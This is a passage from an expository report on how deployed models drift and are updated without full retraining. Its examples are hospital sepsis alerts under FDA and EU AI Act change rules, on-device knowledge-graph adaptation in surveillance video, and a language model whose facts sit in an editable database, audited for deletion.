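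The problem also occurred outside Michigan. Wong, Cao and colleagues found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) that daily alerts rose by 43% around the start of the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

The sepsis model failed for much the same reason as the amiodarone alert. Both had been right for the conditions in which they were created, and nobody had changed the rule or the weights since. Staff repaired the amiodarone alert in a day by adding a number, but the sepsis model had no equivalent line to correct. The hospital could have raised the alert threshold, which is an explicit setting outside the weights, but that would have hidden some real cases along with the false ones. Retraining would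 have required records of many Covid patients with confirmed diagnoses, and hardly any existed in April 2020. Switching the model off was the sensible choice, although staff also lost its correct warnings.

### Slow drift and retraining

Trained models can also fail without anyone noticing. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, about 11 would have sepsis. The model would miss one more of those 11 and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89 than if it performed as well as it did on patients from 2008 to 2010. A hospital would struggle to notice one extra missed case in every hundred admissions without a deliberate check.

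The same study compared ordinary retraining on data up to 2016 with a more elaborate method that also learned from 1,500 recent records without diagnoses. The two missed about the same number of cases.

Retraining a model already in use poses its own problem because the model's alerts can change the records it later learns from. If a correct alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop full sepsis, and the alert will then look like a false alarm in the record. A model retrained on such records could learn to stop warning about patients like those it had helped. A hospital therefore needs to record which patients triggered alerts and how doctors responded, but even then it can be hard to tell what would have happened without treatment.

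A model can also withhold its prediction. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe a sepsis model that checks whether a patient resembles those in its training data and marks unfamiliar cases as indeterminate. They developed it with records of 515,720 patients from two American health systems. This approach should reduce false alarms when the patient population changes suddenly, without waiting for retraining. However, the model still lacks knowledge about the indeterminate patients, who in a pandemic may be the ones doctors are most worried about.

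There is still little evidence on how such models behave over time in real use. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, a study of models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury, notes that most research has used past records and that performance in live clinical settings remains understudied.

### When US law treats software as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software only if it counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support for health professionals that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information and support the professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily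 on the software.

The FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the last condition. Developers should describe in plain language which data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in validation, and should point out any missing patient data. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything.

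Under this test, both handwritten rules and trained models can be either exempt or devices. The FDA's examples of exempt software include reminders for preventive care and for diabetics' blood tests, so the lead and amiodarone alerts would very probably be exempt. A sepsis alarm is a device even if it consists of three handwritten rules. A trained model can be exempt if its developer explains it well enough, but this is harder. The FDA lists as a device a program trained on 100,000 cases that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, partly because the doctor cannot find out which variables most influenced its suggestion.

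A hospital can edit an exempt alert without asking the FDA if the edited version still meets the conditions for exemption, but it is not always clear whether it does. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not settled when a decision is "time critical". The FDA would not regulate a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests, but would regulate the same program if it predicted trouble within 24 hours. An engineer who changed the period from a year to a week could not be sure whether the FDA would regulate the program.

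Independent review also can't protect patients when software fails to make a recommendation. The amiodarone alert failed this way, so the doctor had nothing to review. In discussing over-reliance on software, the FDA recognises that people can overlook something because no prompt appeared. But the exemption still covers routine reminders, presumably because the agency thinks the risk is low.

### Change control plans

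If software is a medical device, its manufacturer generally needs a new FDA authorization before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The threshold is lower for devices that go through the agency's strictest approval process. A manufacturer that retrained a model every quarter might therefore have to make four submissions a year.

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. According to a law firm's summary, Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*,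 the plan also has to cover what triggers retraining and when to roll back an update.

For a sepsis model, a plan might allow yearly retraining on recent patients, with the same inputs and purpose. It could require the manufacturer to test each version on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, and to release it only if it missed no more cases than the previous version. This would deal well with slow drift, but a pandemic is harder to plan for. If the manufacturer wanted to add a Covid test result as an input, it would probably need a new submission unless the plan already allowed for a similar change.

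Whether a change requires a new FDA submission generally depends on what the change could do, so editing one rule in a sepsis alarm may require one, just as retraining may. It is less clear whether a manufacturer could include rule edits in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In the 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA defines AI broadly enough that some rule-based systems might qualify, but says that most of the plans it has reviewed concern machine learning. The law also allows plans for other devices, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a final guidance for medical devices in general among its priorities. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that a document published by an international group of regulators in August 2026 applies to changes in medical device software, whether or not the software uses AI.

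These rules were written with commercial manufacturers in mind and are less suited to hospitals that build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic hospitals develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* quotes three experts who support the idea.

### Changes under the EU AI Act

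The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its own test for changes to "high-risk" AI systems. In its original form, the Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device. The provider must show through an assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

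Article 43 adds that changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles an American change control plan. The Act's preamble describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, so the provision may not cover a company that retrains its model by hand each quarter. Such a company may not need the provision, because the general definition of a substantial change already excludes planned ones.

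How the Act applies to knowledge-base edits is less certain. First, the system may not count as AI. The preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, but includes systems that infer conclusions from encoded knowledge. The amiodarone alert is probably excluded. An expert system that chains hundreds of rules together might not be, and the Act sets no number of rules or steps above which a system counts as AI. Second, it is unclear whether a database that a trained model consults is part of the AI system. If it is, an unplanned edit could be a substantial modification, but only if it affected compliance or the intended purpose. Correcting a drug's code would hardly do so, but adding instructions for treating children to a system assessed for adults probably would.

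None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Medical device law has its own rules on changes, which also apply to rule-based software.

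| Change | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a code in a routine reminder | No review | Probably outside the Act |
| Editing a rule in a sepsis alarm | New submission if the effect could be significant | Unclear whether the alarm is AI; if so, the test for substantial modification applies |
| Retraining a sepsis model as planned | No new submission if the FDA authorized the plan | No new assessment if the first one covered the plan |
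| Retraining it in an unplanned way | New submission if the effect could be significant | New assessment if compliance or purpose is affected |
| New drug codes or new kinds of patient, with no change to the software | No submission | No new assessment, but the provider must monitor performance |

The last row describes both the amiodarone alert and the sepsis model. A review that begins when someone changes the software would have missed both problems. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises this issue for generative AI. Under the FDA's quality rules, a design change prompts new checks after release, but performance can drift even when the design stays the same.

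The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, suggests regular benchmark tests, clinician reviews of sample outputs, and monitoring for declining performance. The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to impose such measures. More general guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been in draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency hopes to finish it in the 2027 fiscal year. Even then, it would not cover a routine reminder like the amiodarone alert, so hospitals will have to find future code changes themselves.

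## Surveillance cameras that adapt a knowledge graph on the device

People wrote every edit to XCON's rules and to the hospital alerts. *Continuous GNN-based Anomaly Detection on Edge using Efficient Adaptive Knowledge Graph Learning* (2024), by Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, describes a surveillance system that changes its knowledge graph automatically. The system looks for crimes in video and runs on an edge device, a small computer near the camera. Its designers say that updating the graph there removes the need for updates from the cloud. The system changes the graph by gradient descent, so the update is itself a kind of training, which makes the system a weaker example of knowledge-base updates replacing retraining.

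### From GPT-4's concepts to a score

The system builds on *MissionGNN* (2024), which came from much the same team. Yun, Na and colleagues wanted to use a large language model's knowledge without running such a model on every video frame, so they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 in advance for concepts related to each type of crime and stored the answers as a graph.

In the on-device version, GPT-4 first lists a layer of concepts for an event such as robbery. It then adds a second layer that follows from the first and draws edges between the two. A program checks each new layer for repeated concepts and for edges that skip a layer. It sends errors back to GPT-4 and deletes whatever is still wrong after a set number of attempts. The finished graph also has an input node for the video frame and an output node for the result.

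To compare concepts with pictures, the system uses ImageBind, an existing model that turns both words and images into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, and related words and images get similar lists. A small neural network then passes information through the graph, one layer at a time. It first applies a trained transformation to all the embeddings. Then, for each node in the next layer, it computes

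new x = average of (s × x) over all nodes s that feed into x

where × multiplies the two lists number by number. For example, a frame with the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and a concept with (0.8, 0.5) give (0.72, 0.05). The first number stays large because it was large in both. The actual network uses eight numbers per node. A final stage combines the results from 30 consecutive frames and estimates the probability that the current frame is normal. The anomaly score is one minus that probability.

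When Yun and colleagues introduced MissionGNN, they warned that GPT-4 can significantly impair detection if it chooses poor terms for the graph.

### One update, step by step

The researchers train the network on labelled videos, freeze its weights and install it. The device then monitors the average anomaly score. Suppose the average over the last 1,000 frames is 0.05 lower than it was at some earlier time. The device calculates

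K = |change in mean score| × N = 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

where N is the number of recent frames. It assumes that the 50 highest-scoring frames show anomalies, and uses gradient descent to adjust the embeddings of the concept nodes accordingly. All other weights stay the same.

A simple case shows why the formula might work. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 frames show stealing and score 1, while the rest score 0. If robbery replaces stealing and the network scores the robbery frames near 0, the mean falls by about 0.05, so K is about 50, the number of missed frames. The robbery frames must still score slightly higher than ordinary ones, or the device will pick the wrong frames.

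But the mean also falls by 0.05 if the thefts stop. K is still 50, so the device labels 50 frames of ordinary customers as crimes. The designers recommend tuning N and the comparison time on validation data, which may make these errors less frequent, but a lower mean alone doesn't show whether there is a new kind of crime or just less crime.

After each update, the device also measures how far each node's embedding has moved. If the movements are not growing, the device keeps the node, on the assumption that it is settling on a concept. If they are growing, the device deletes the node and its edges and adds a new node to the same layer, with a random embedding and random connections. This removes the concept that GPT-4 wrote for the old node, and the new node has no meaning until later updates shape it.

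### Stealing, robbery and explosions

Yun and colleagues tested the method on UCF-Crime, a collection of 1,900 surveillance videos that covers 13 types of incident. They let the system adapt to one of three types (stealing, robbery or explosions), then switched to another while keeping the same ordinary videos.

The measure of detection was AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC dropped noticeably after a switch between similar crimes but soon recovered. It improved more slowly after a switch to a very different type of incident.

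A separate comparison used a scenario in which the crime switched between stealing and robbery four times a month. In the cloud version, GPT-4 wrote a new graph at each change, while the device adapted its graph once a day.

| | New graphs from the cloud | Adaptation on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Computing for updates, per month | 4 × 10¹⁵ operations | 3 × 10¹⁰ operations |
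| Data sent for updates, per month | About 2 GB | None |
| Human involvement in updates | Yes | No |

An AUC of 0.91 means the system ranks nine pairs in 100 wrongly, against seven for the cloud version. This is a small loss, though the average leaves out explosions, which involve the harder kind of switch. The device needs about 130,000 times less computing for its updates. But GPT-4 takes only about a minute to write a graph, or four minutes a month, so the saving matters little for a camera with a good connection. The method is more attractive for cameras that have no connection, or whose owners don't want one.

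The researchers also did not compare their system with cloud retraining, in which developers collect labelled videos of the new crime and retrain all the weights. Their baseline replaced the graph instead. A simpler alternative is to train the model on every crime type from the start. When Yun and colleagues trained MissionGNN on all 13 types at once, it reached an AUC of 0.98 for stealing and 0.81 for robbery. Such a system does not need to adapt when thieves turn to robbery. Adaptation would be most useful for crimes that nobody had anticipated, but the test used only crimes from a known list.

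Another limitation of AUC is that it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update halved every score, an alarm set to sound at 0.8 would never sound again, but the AUC would not change.

### Why this is a form of training

The node embeddings are weights because gradient descent sets them just as it sets the network's other numbers, even though the designers store them in a graph and can attach a word to each. The method trains a small part of the network and freezes the rest, so it closely resembles prompt tuning, in which researchers freeze a language model and train only a few embeddings placed beside its input.

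A person who edits a graph normally has a reason for the change. When Digital withdrew a cabinet, for example, an engineer could write a rule against using it, and a colleague could object. Gradient descent works from 50 frames and an error, and can move every node a little. If an operator later finds that one of those frames showed a customer putting a phone in her own pocket, the operator cannot remove the effect of that frame alone and, as with other retraining, can only restore an earlier copy. The adapted part is fairly small, so daily copies should take little storage, but the designers describe no log or rollback.

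### Reading the nodes as words

Yun and colleagues say that the adapted graph remains readable. To read a node, a program finds the words or word fragments in ImageBind's vocabulary whose embeddings are closest to the node's. When the target changed from stealing to robbery, one node moved from "Sneaky" towards "Firearm", which seems sensible. They admit that the retrieved words may not always make sense, because an embedding can capture something the vocabulary has no word for.

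A more serious problem is that the nearest words may make perfect sense and still be wrong. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained prompts for the language model GPT-2 on five text-classification tasks, while also pulling each prompt's embeddings towards an unrelated text of their choice. On most tasks, the nearest words reproduced over 90% of that text, while accuracy usually stayed within about 2% of the best prompt's. A prompt could therefore classify film reviews well even though its nearest words read like instructions for a different task.

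The researchers searched for misleading prompts, so their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them. But *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) describes such readings as often misleading or uninformative. Patel, Wang and colleagues found in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) that training GPT-2's prompts to be more interpretable made them worse at their tasks.

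However, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that in a model that handles both images and text, replacing each learned embedding with its nearest word kept most of the improvement. The words were therefore a fair account of what that model had learned. The surveillance graph could be checked the same way, by replacing every adapted node with its nearest word and measuring the AUC again. Yun and colleagues instead give examples of words that changed, which is much weaker evidence.

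No person looks at the change before it takes effect, so even an accurate translation would not be a review. Someone who later read "Firearm" would know roughly what the node had come to represent, but not which frames had changed it or whether any of them showed a gun.

### Learning from mistaken labels

The device takes its labels from its own scores. If the network mistakes hurrying people for robbers, frames of them will appear among the top K. The update then raises the scores of similar frames, so hurrying people rank higher the next time. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls this confirmation bias.

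Over many updates, such errors can lead a model that learns from its own predictions to assign every input to a few classes, as Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) describe in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. One remedy is to restore the original weights at regular intervals, but this also erases anything useful the model has learned. Lim and colleagues instead reset the model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated, beginning with the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to start.

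The speed of updating also matters. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports experiments in which an existing self-labelling method classified artificially degraded photographs. The method collapsed in four of eight runs with aggressive updates and in none of three runs with gentler ones. The surveillance device may well be more stable because it updates once a day and freezes most of its weights, but its designers have not published a long test that would show this.

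They also report no separate retest of the earlier crime after each switch. Their alternating schedule does bring stealing back, but the device can then learn it again. A camera that forgot stealing whenever robbery took over, and relearned it within a day or two, could still have a good average. The concern is realistic, since Hashimoto, Konishi and colleagues (2025), in *CADE*, found that video detectors trained on one scene after another miss more incidents in the earlier scenes. (In factory inspection, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?*, avoid this by keeping the old detectors and choosing between them.)

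*EvoSherlock* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns new kinds of incident from a few labelled videos. It accepts new weights only if performance on the original incidents falls by no more than a set amount and performance on the new kind rises by enough. Otherwise it adjusts its approach or rolls back. An on-device graph could use the same check if someone stored labelled clips on the device. Fan and colleagues also had to deal with stored entries that retraining makes stale. Their system keeps a reference embedding for each kind of incident, and after the weights change, the same video no longer produces a matching embedding. The surveillance graph largely avoids this problem because ImageBind stays frozen.

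### Later systems and field trials

The team next returned to labelled data. In *MissionHD*, Yun, Hassan and colleagues (2025) say that graphs written by language models are generic and may contain irrelevant nodes and edges, so they train on labelled videos to decide which edges to keep or add. This raised the average AUC across the crimes in UCF-Crime from 0.73 to 0.83, and a second round brought no further gain. The result suggests that a fresh graph from GPT-4, the cloud baseline in the earlier test, could be improved a lot.

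Other researchers keep the explicit material in a form that people could edit. In *Cerberus* (2025), AI models describe normal footage from a scene and turn the descriptions into general written rules. *PANDA* (2025) has a language model write 20 detection rules for each type of incident. A shop manager could correct one of these rules without knowing anything about embeddings. *MemoVAD* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines a small detector on the device with a memory of examples that a larger model has verified. This gives the detector a second opinion, though it still needs some contact with the cloud.

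The on-device graph method does not seem to have had a field trial, but a group in North Carolina has tested self-labelled retraining with real cameras. In *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection*, Yao, Rashvand and colleagues (2026) used ten days of footage from six cameras in an American shop. Their models learn what normal movement looks like and retrain every half-day or day on frames they have scored as normal. This reverses the main risk, because a theft that the model misses can enter the training data as normal behaviour.

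The group added three safeguards. They fixed the cutoff score below which a frame counts as normal, mixed one known anomalous frame into the training data for every nine normal ones, and released new weights only on a set schedule. When they let the cutoff move after each update, false alarms fluctuated considerably. Retrained models beat fixed ones in 91.6% of comparisons. But the best fixed model trained on the shop's own footage had an AUC of 0.87 on thefts staged by researchers and only 0.63 on 53 real ones, so a good score on a test collection may be a poor guide to how well a model will work in a particular shop.

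In *YUTELA*, Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger system for 170 hours with 31 existing cameras at four public sites. Each time a camera had collected about a million usable frames, a central server retrained that camera's own model and sent back new weights. The server did this 101 times, using about 6.6% of one graphics processor's time. This weakens the argument that central retraining takes too much computing, at least for small models and cameras with a network connection.

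The trial did not show whether the new weights were better. Measuring that would have required people to label incidents for every camera, and Yao and colleagues left it for later work. They also plan to let users report false alarms and missed incidents. These reports would supply labels from outside the model, but would not include thefts that nobody noticed.

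## A language model that keeps its facts in a database

An ordinary language model stores facts and language skills in the same weights, so nobody can find a single fact and delete it. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) describes a model designed to store the two separately. Its weights hold grammar and general knowledge, and it looks up specific facts, such as a person's date of birth, in a database that people can read and edit. The Cornell University team later renamed the design the Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM). If it works as intended, an operator can change a fact by editing its database entry, and the weights contain no older version that could resurface.

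### Learning to look facts up

The team started with about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the specific facts in 1,000 documents and wrote each one as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769". After filtering out poor examples, the researchers trained a smaller model on the rest and used it to mark up the whole collection. The resulting database, in effect a knowledge graph, had 54.6 million entries.

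The facts also stayed in the training text, each with a lookup in front of it. A sentence about Napoleon's birth would contain the query (Napoleon, birth date), then the date returned by the database, then the date again as part of the sentence.

A language model normally learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Training reduces the error

L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and the sum covers every token in the text. Zhao and colleagues left the results of lookups out of this sum. Suppose, treating the date as a single token, that the model gives the correct date a probability of 1%. In ordinary training this adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the error, and the weights shift to make the date more likely next time. After enough repetitions the model has memorised it. If the sum skips the result, a bad guess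 costs nothing, so the training step does not push the date into the weights. The second copy of the date does count, but by then the model can copy it from the result. It therefore learns when to ask, what to ask for and how to use the answer.

When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a query. The software pauses the model, turns the query into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of the stored entries. It then inserts the value from the closest match, and the model continues writing. If the closest match has a similarity below 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, the software inserts "unknown" instead. Because the matching is approximate, a query for "date of birth" can find an entry labelled "birth date", but a query can also return a similar entry when the right one is missing.

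### Performance for its size

Zhao and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary one of the same size and design, trained on the same text without lookups. One test measured the share of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supported. In another, the models completed short factual statements.

| Model | Number of weights | Supported claims in biographies | Statements completed correctly |
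|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 382 million | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| LMLM with the database off | 382 million | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2, an ordinary model from Meta | 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% |

The LMLM came close to Llama 2, which has 18 times as many weights, and it matched the ordinary model of its own size on five tests of general language understanding. The comparison with Llama 2 is somewhat generous, since the LMLM trained only on Wikipedia and the factual tests mostly cover the kind of fact that Wikipedia contains. The researchers also forced the LMLM to look up a fact at the blank in each statement. When they scored only the first word of each completion, its advantage over the ordinary model nearly vanished (34.6% against 34.5%).

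With the database off, the model still completed 38.5% of the statements. Many of them are partly guessable, such as one that says a man born in 1968 is an Indian something, where the answer is "actor". But the figure shows that leaving facts out of the error reduces memorisation without eliminating it, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

The design also limits what an edit can express. Each fact has to fit the form of an entity, a relation and a value, which suits a birth date but not the disguised payments that the bank's screener had to learn to recognise. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this limit by storing short passages of text, each linked to its source document. The model searches for them with an embedding it produces instead of a written query. A version with 360 million weights answered 21.7% of a set of hard factual questions, against 1.3% for an ordinary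 model trained on the same text. GPT-4o mini, a much more capable model overall, scored about the same as the 360-million-weight version without a database to consult.

Feldman and colleagues also report some evidence that new entries can replace further training. When they enlarged the database from 240 million entries to 2.2 billion, the same model became substantially better at predicting ordinary web text. However, the model produces the embeddings that it searches, so fine-tuning it could leave the whole index out of date, which they list as an open problem. The video system EvoSherlock had the same problem with its stored reference embeddings. The 2025 LMLM should mostly avoid it because a separate, unchanging model does its matching.

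### How this differs from ordinary retrieval

One can also add retrieval to a normal model, which is much easier because it requires no new training. However, the weights still contain whatever the model memorised earlier. If a company replaces its chief executive, an editor can correct the documents, and the model then has the new name in its input and the old one in its weights. If the editor deletes the documents, the old name is still in the weights. (Researchers can also alter single facts inside the weights, which has its own risks.)

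Zhao and colleagues tested both approaches with models of about 355 million weights. Retrieval raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 15.2% to 20.1%, while the LMLM reached 23.9%. On statement completion, ordinary retrieval scored 75.8% and the LMLM 58.7%, perhaps because whole Wikipedia passages cover more than single facts do. Control over the model's knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to use an LMLM than accuracy.

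To test this control, the researchers used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained a model on all of it, then deleted the database entries behind 5% of the questions. A statistical test could not distinguish the edited model from one that had never seen those questions, and the edited model still performed about as well on everything else. A leading method that removes facts by further training damaged other abilities.

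This is a good result, but one test score cannot show why a deleted fact is gone or where it remains if it survives. The authors are also fictional, so their facts probably appear in few other entries. The team did not test replacing an old value with a new one, which most updates require.

### The deletion audit

In July 2026, Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined deletion fact by fact. They used the released LMLM with 382 million weights and asked each question under three conditions:

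- The database is intact and retrieval is on.
- The fact is gone from the database and retrieval is on.
- The fact is gone from the database and retrieval is off.

For a fact f, parametric leakage L(f) is 1 if the model still gives the deleted answer with retrieval off, and 0 otherwise. That answer must come from the weights or from a lucky guess. Retrieval-mediated correctness R(f) is 1 if the model gives the deleted answer only with retrieval on, so something left in the database must have supplied it.

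To delete a fact, Raeesi and Roed removed its entry and every entry that expressed the same fact under known alternative names. They did this for 2,038 entries and asked the model about each in six ways, such as a direct question or a sentence to complete. They counted each pairing of an entry with a phrasing as a separate deletion, for a total of 12,228. A hundred entries came from the database released with the model. The rest came from 12 small databases they built about countries, politicians and sports, in four versions designed to make deletion harder or easier.

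| Database | What it contains | Correct when intact | Deleted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | Facts from Wikipedia | About 46% | 0.7% |
| Plain | One entry per fact | About 33% | 3.7% |
| Aliases | Facts under alternative names | About 33% | 6.2% |
| Confusable neighbours | Extra entries on the same subject with different answers | About 46% | 7.2% |
| Near-duplicates | Extra entries that lead to the same answer | About 33% | 13.6% |

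Parametric leakage was 0.11%, or about 14 of the 12,228 answers. Almost every deleted answer that survived did so through retrieval.

### One fact under the three conditions

One of the country databases contains the entry "United States, capital, Washington, D.C." and a near-duplicate, "Government of United States, seat of government, Washington, D.C." When the database is intact, a query about the American capital has an exact match.

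Raeesi and Roed then delete the first entry. The near-duplicate has a different subject and relation, so their procedure does not delete it. When the model queries the database for the capital, the search returns the near-duplicate as the closest match, and the model still answers "Washington, D.C."

With retrieval off, the model has no entry to read, and it gave the deleted answer in only about 2 of 1,080 cases for this database. If the model still answers "Washington" after the deletion but stops when retrieval is turned off, the near-duplicate must have supplied the answer, and the log of retrieved entries shows which entry it was.

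A different database had no near-duplicate but had the entry "United States, largest city, New York City". After the same deletion, the search returned this entry and the model named New York City as the capital. This may be worse than still giving the original answer, since the deletion turned a correct answer into a confident mistake. An operator who wants to correct a fact should therefore replace its value rather than delete the entry.

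### How much the audit establishes

With an intact database, the model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and a fact it could never retrieve will seem forgotten after it is deleted. Three of the 12 custom databases scored close to zero even when intact, and they account for almost a quarter of the deletions. One of them was the near-duplicate database about politicians, which lowers the average of 13.6%. In the near-duplicate database about countries, about 35% of the deleted answers came back.

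The low figure for the released database is also uncertain. It represents 4 answers out of 600, and those 600 concern only 100 facts.

One setting probably raised the number of surviving answers. If no entry reached the similarity cut-off of 0.6, the audit's software used the closest entry anyway, whereas Zhao and colleagues' software inserted "unknown". This may explain why even the plain databases, which had no duplicates, returned 3.7% of the deleted answers. If two countries share a currency, for example, the entry for one can supply the answer for the other. Enforcing the cut-off would presumably let fewer deleted answers survive but cause more lookups to find nothing.

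Another setting may have made leakage look smaller than it is. With retrieval off, the software still made the model more likely to attempt lookups and returned "unknown" to each one. The model had learned to copy results, so it may have copied "unknown" even when its weights could have supplied the answer. That would help explain why leakage was 0.11% when the same model completed 38.5% of statements in the earlier test. Feldman and colleagues blocked lookups altogether for their newer model, which then had to answer in plain text. It completed 33.3% of the statements but answered only 0.5% of the hard factual questions. The weights of such models probably retain common or guessable facts and very few obscure ones.

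More important for auditability, a reviewer can find out why an answer survived a deletion. The log lists the entries that the search returned, so the reviewer can delete or correct the one responsible. An ordinary model has no such entry to inspect when a deleted fact reappears. But the reviewer first has to discover that the answer survived, which means testing several phrasings after each deletion, much as a hospital needs test patients to check its alerts.

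How completely an editor can delete a fact therefore depends on how the database is built. Raeesi and Roed suggest storing alternative names as pointers to a single record, so that one deletion covers them all. They also suggest deleting every entry within a certain similarity of the target. That could also remove true, separate facts that an editor may want to keep, such as the seat of the American government. If the purpose is to protect someone's privacy, deleting too much is probably better than deleting too little. For a routine correction, an editor would do better to review the neighbouring entries one by one.

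### When the passage and the weights disagree

Few organisations will train a language model from scratch to get this kind of control, so most will have to use ordinary retrieval. Old facts can then remain in the weights as well as in the documents. The weights alone may contain both the old fact and the new one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that models often name a former office-holder even though the researchers can get them to name the current one. The researchers could switch the answer in 72–85% of such cases by altering the network's internal signals at a single layer.

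Estimates of how often a model follows a retrieved passage over its own weights vary enormously. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) collects several and argues that the studies differ mainly in the evidence they supplied:

- In a 2021 study, researchers swapped one name for another in a passage, and models kept to their memorised answer 47% of the time.
- In a 2024 study, researchers supplied fluent passages written to support the new answer, and models followed them 96% of the time.
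- In a 2022 study, models that read 50 to 100 passages gave the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

These results are encouraging for anyone who updates a model by editing documents, because the model usually follows a well-written correction. But the same tendency lowers accuracy when a passage is wrong. On questions that GPT-5.2 could answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when researchers added plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

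Studies conflict on whether facts that change often are harder to correct this way. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that frequent change was the strongest and most consistent sign that a model would resist the supplied text. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study that found the opposite. It also points out that the data behind the first result used the number of Wikipedia edits to measure change, so many of the "changing" facts had stayed the same. Both original studies used only models with about seven billion weights, so neither settles the question for current models.

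### Old and new passages together

A knowledge base that people edit for years is likely to contain both old and new versions of the same fact. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models on facts that had changed between successive copies of Wikipedia. They told each model the current date and when each passage was last modified, and instructed it to prioritize the newest information. The table shows the share of correct answers when the input contained one current passage and two irrelevant ones, and when it also contained one outdated passage.

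| Model | No outdated passage | Outdated passage added, most relevant first | Same passages, newest first | Same passages, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 93% | 81% | 88% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 89% | 69% | 69% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 77% | 54% | 41% | 62% |

With the passages in order of relevance, the outdated one raised the share of wrong answers from 4–5% to 15–20%. In the remaining cases the models did not commit to an answer. The order of the passages mattered a great deal. The larger Llama model did best with the newest passage first, while Qwen did best with it last, so an operator who tuned the order for one model could get worse results after switching to another. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

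An outdated database entry can do more harm than a missing one. When the search found only the outdated passage, the models did worse than with no useful passage. They repeated its claims with confidence, whereas with nothing relevant to read, they tended to answer that they did not know.

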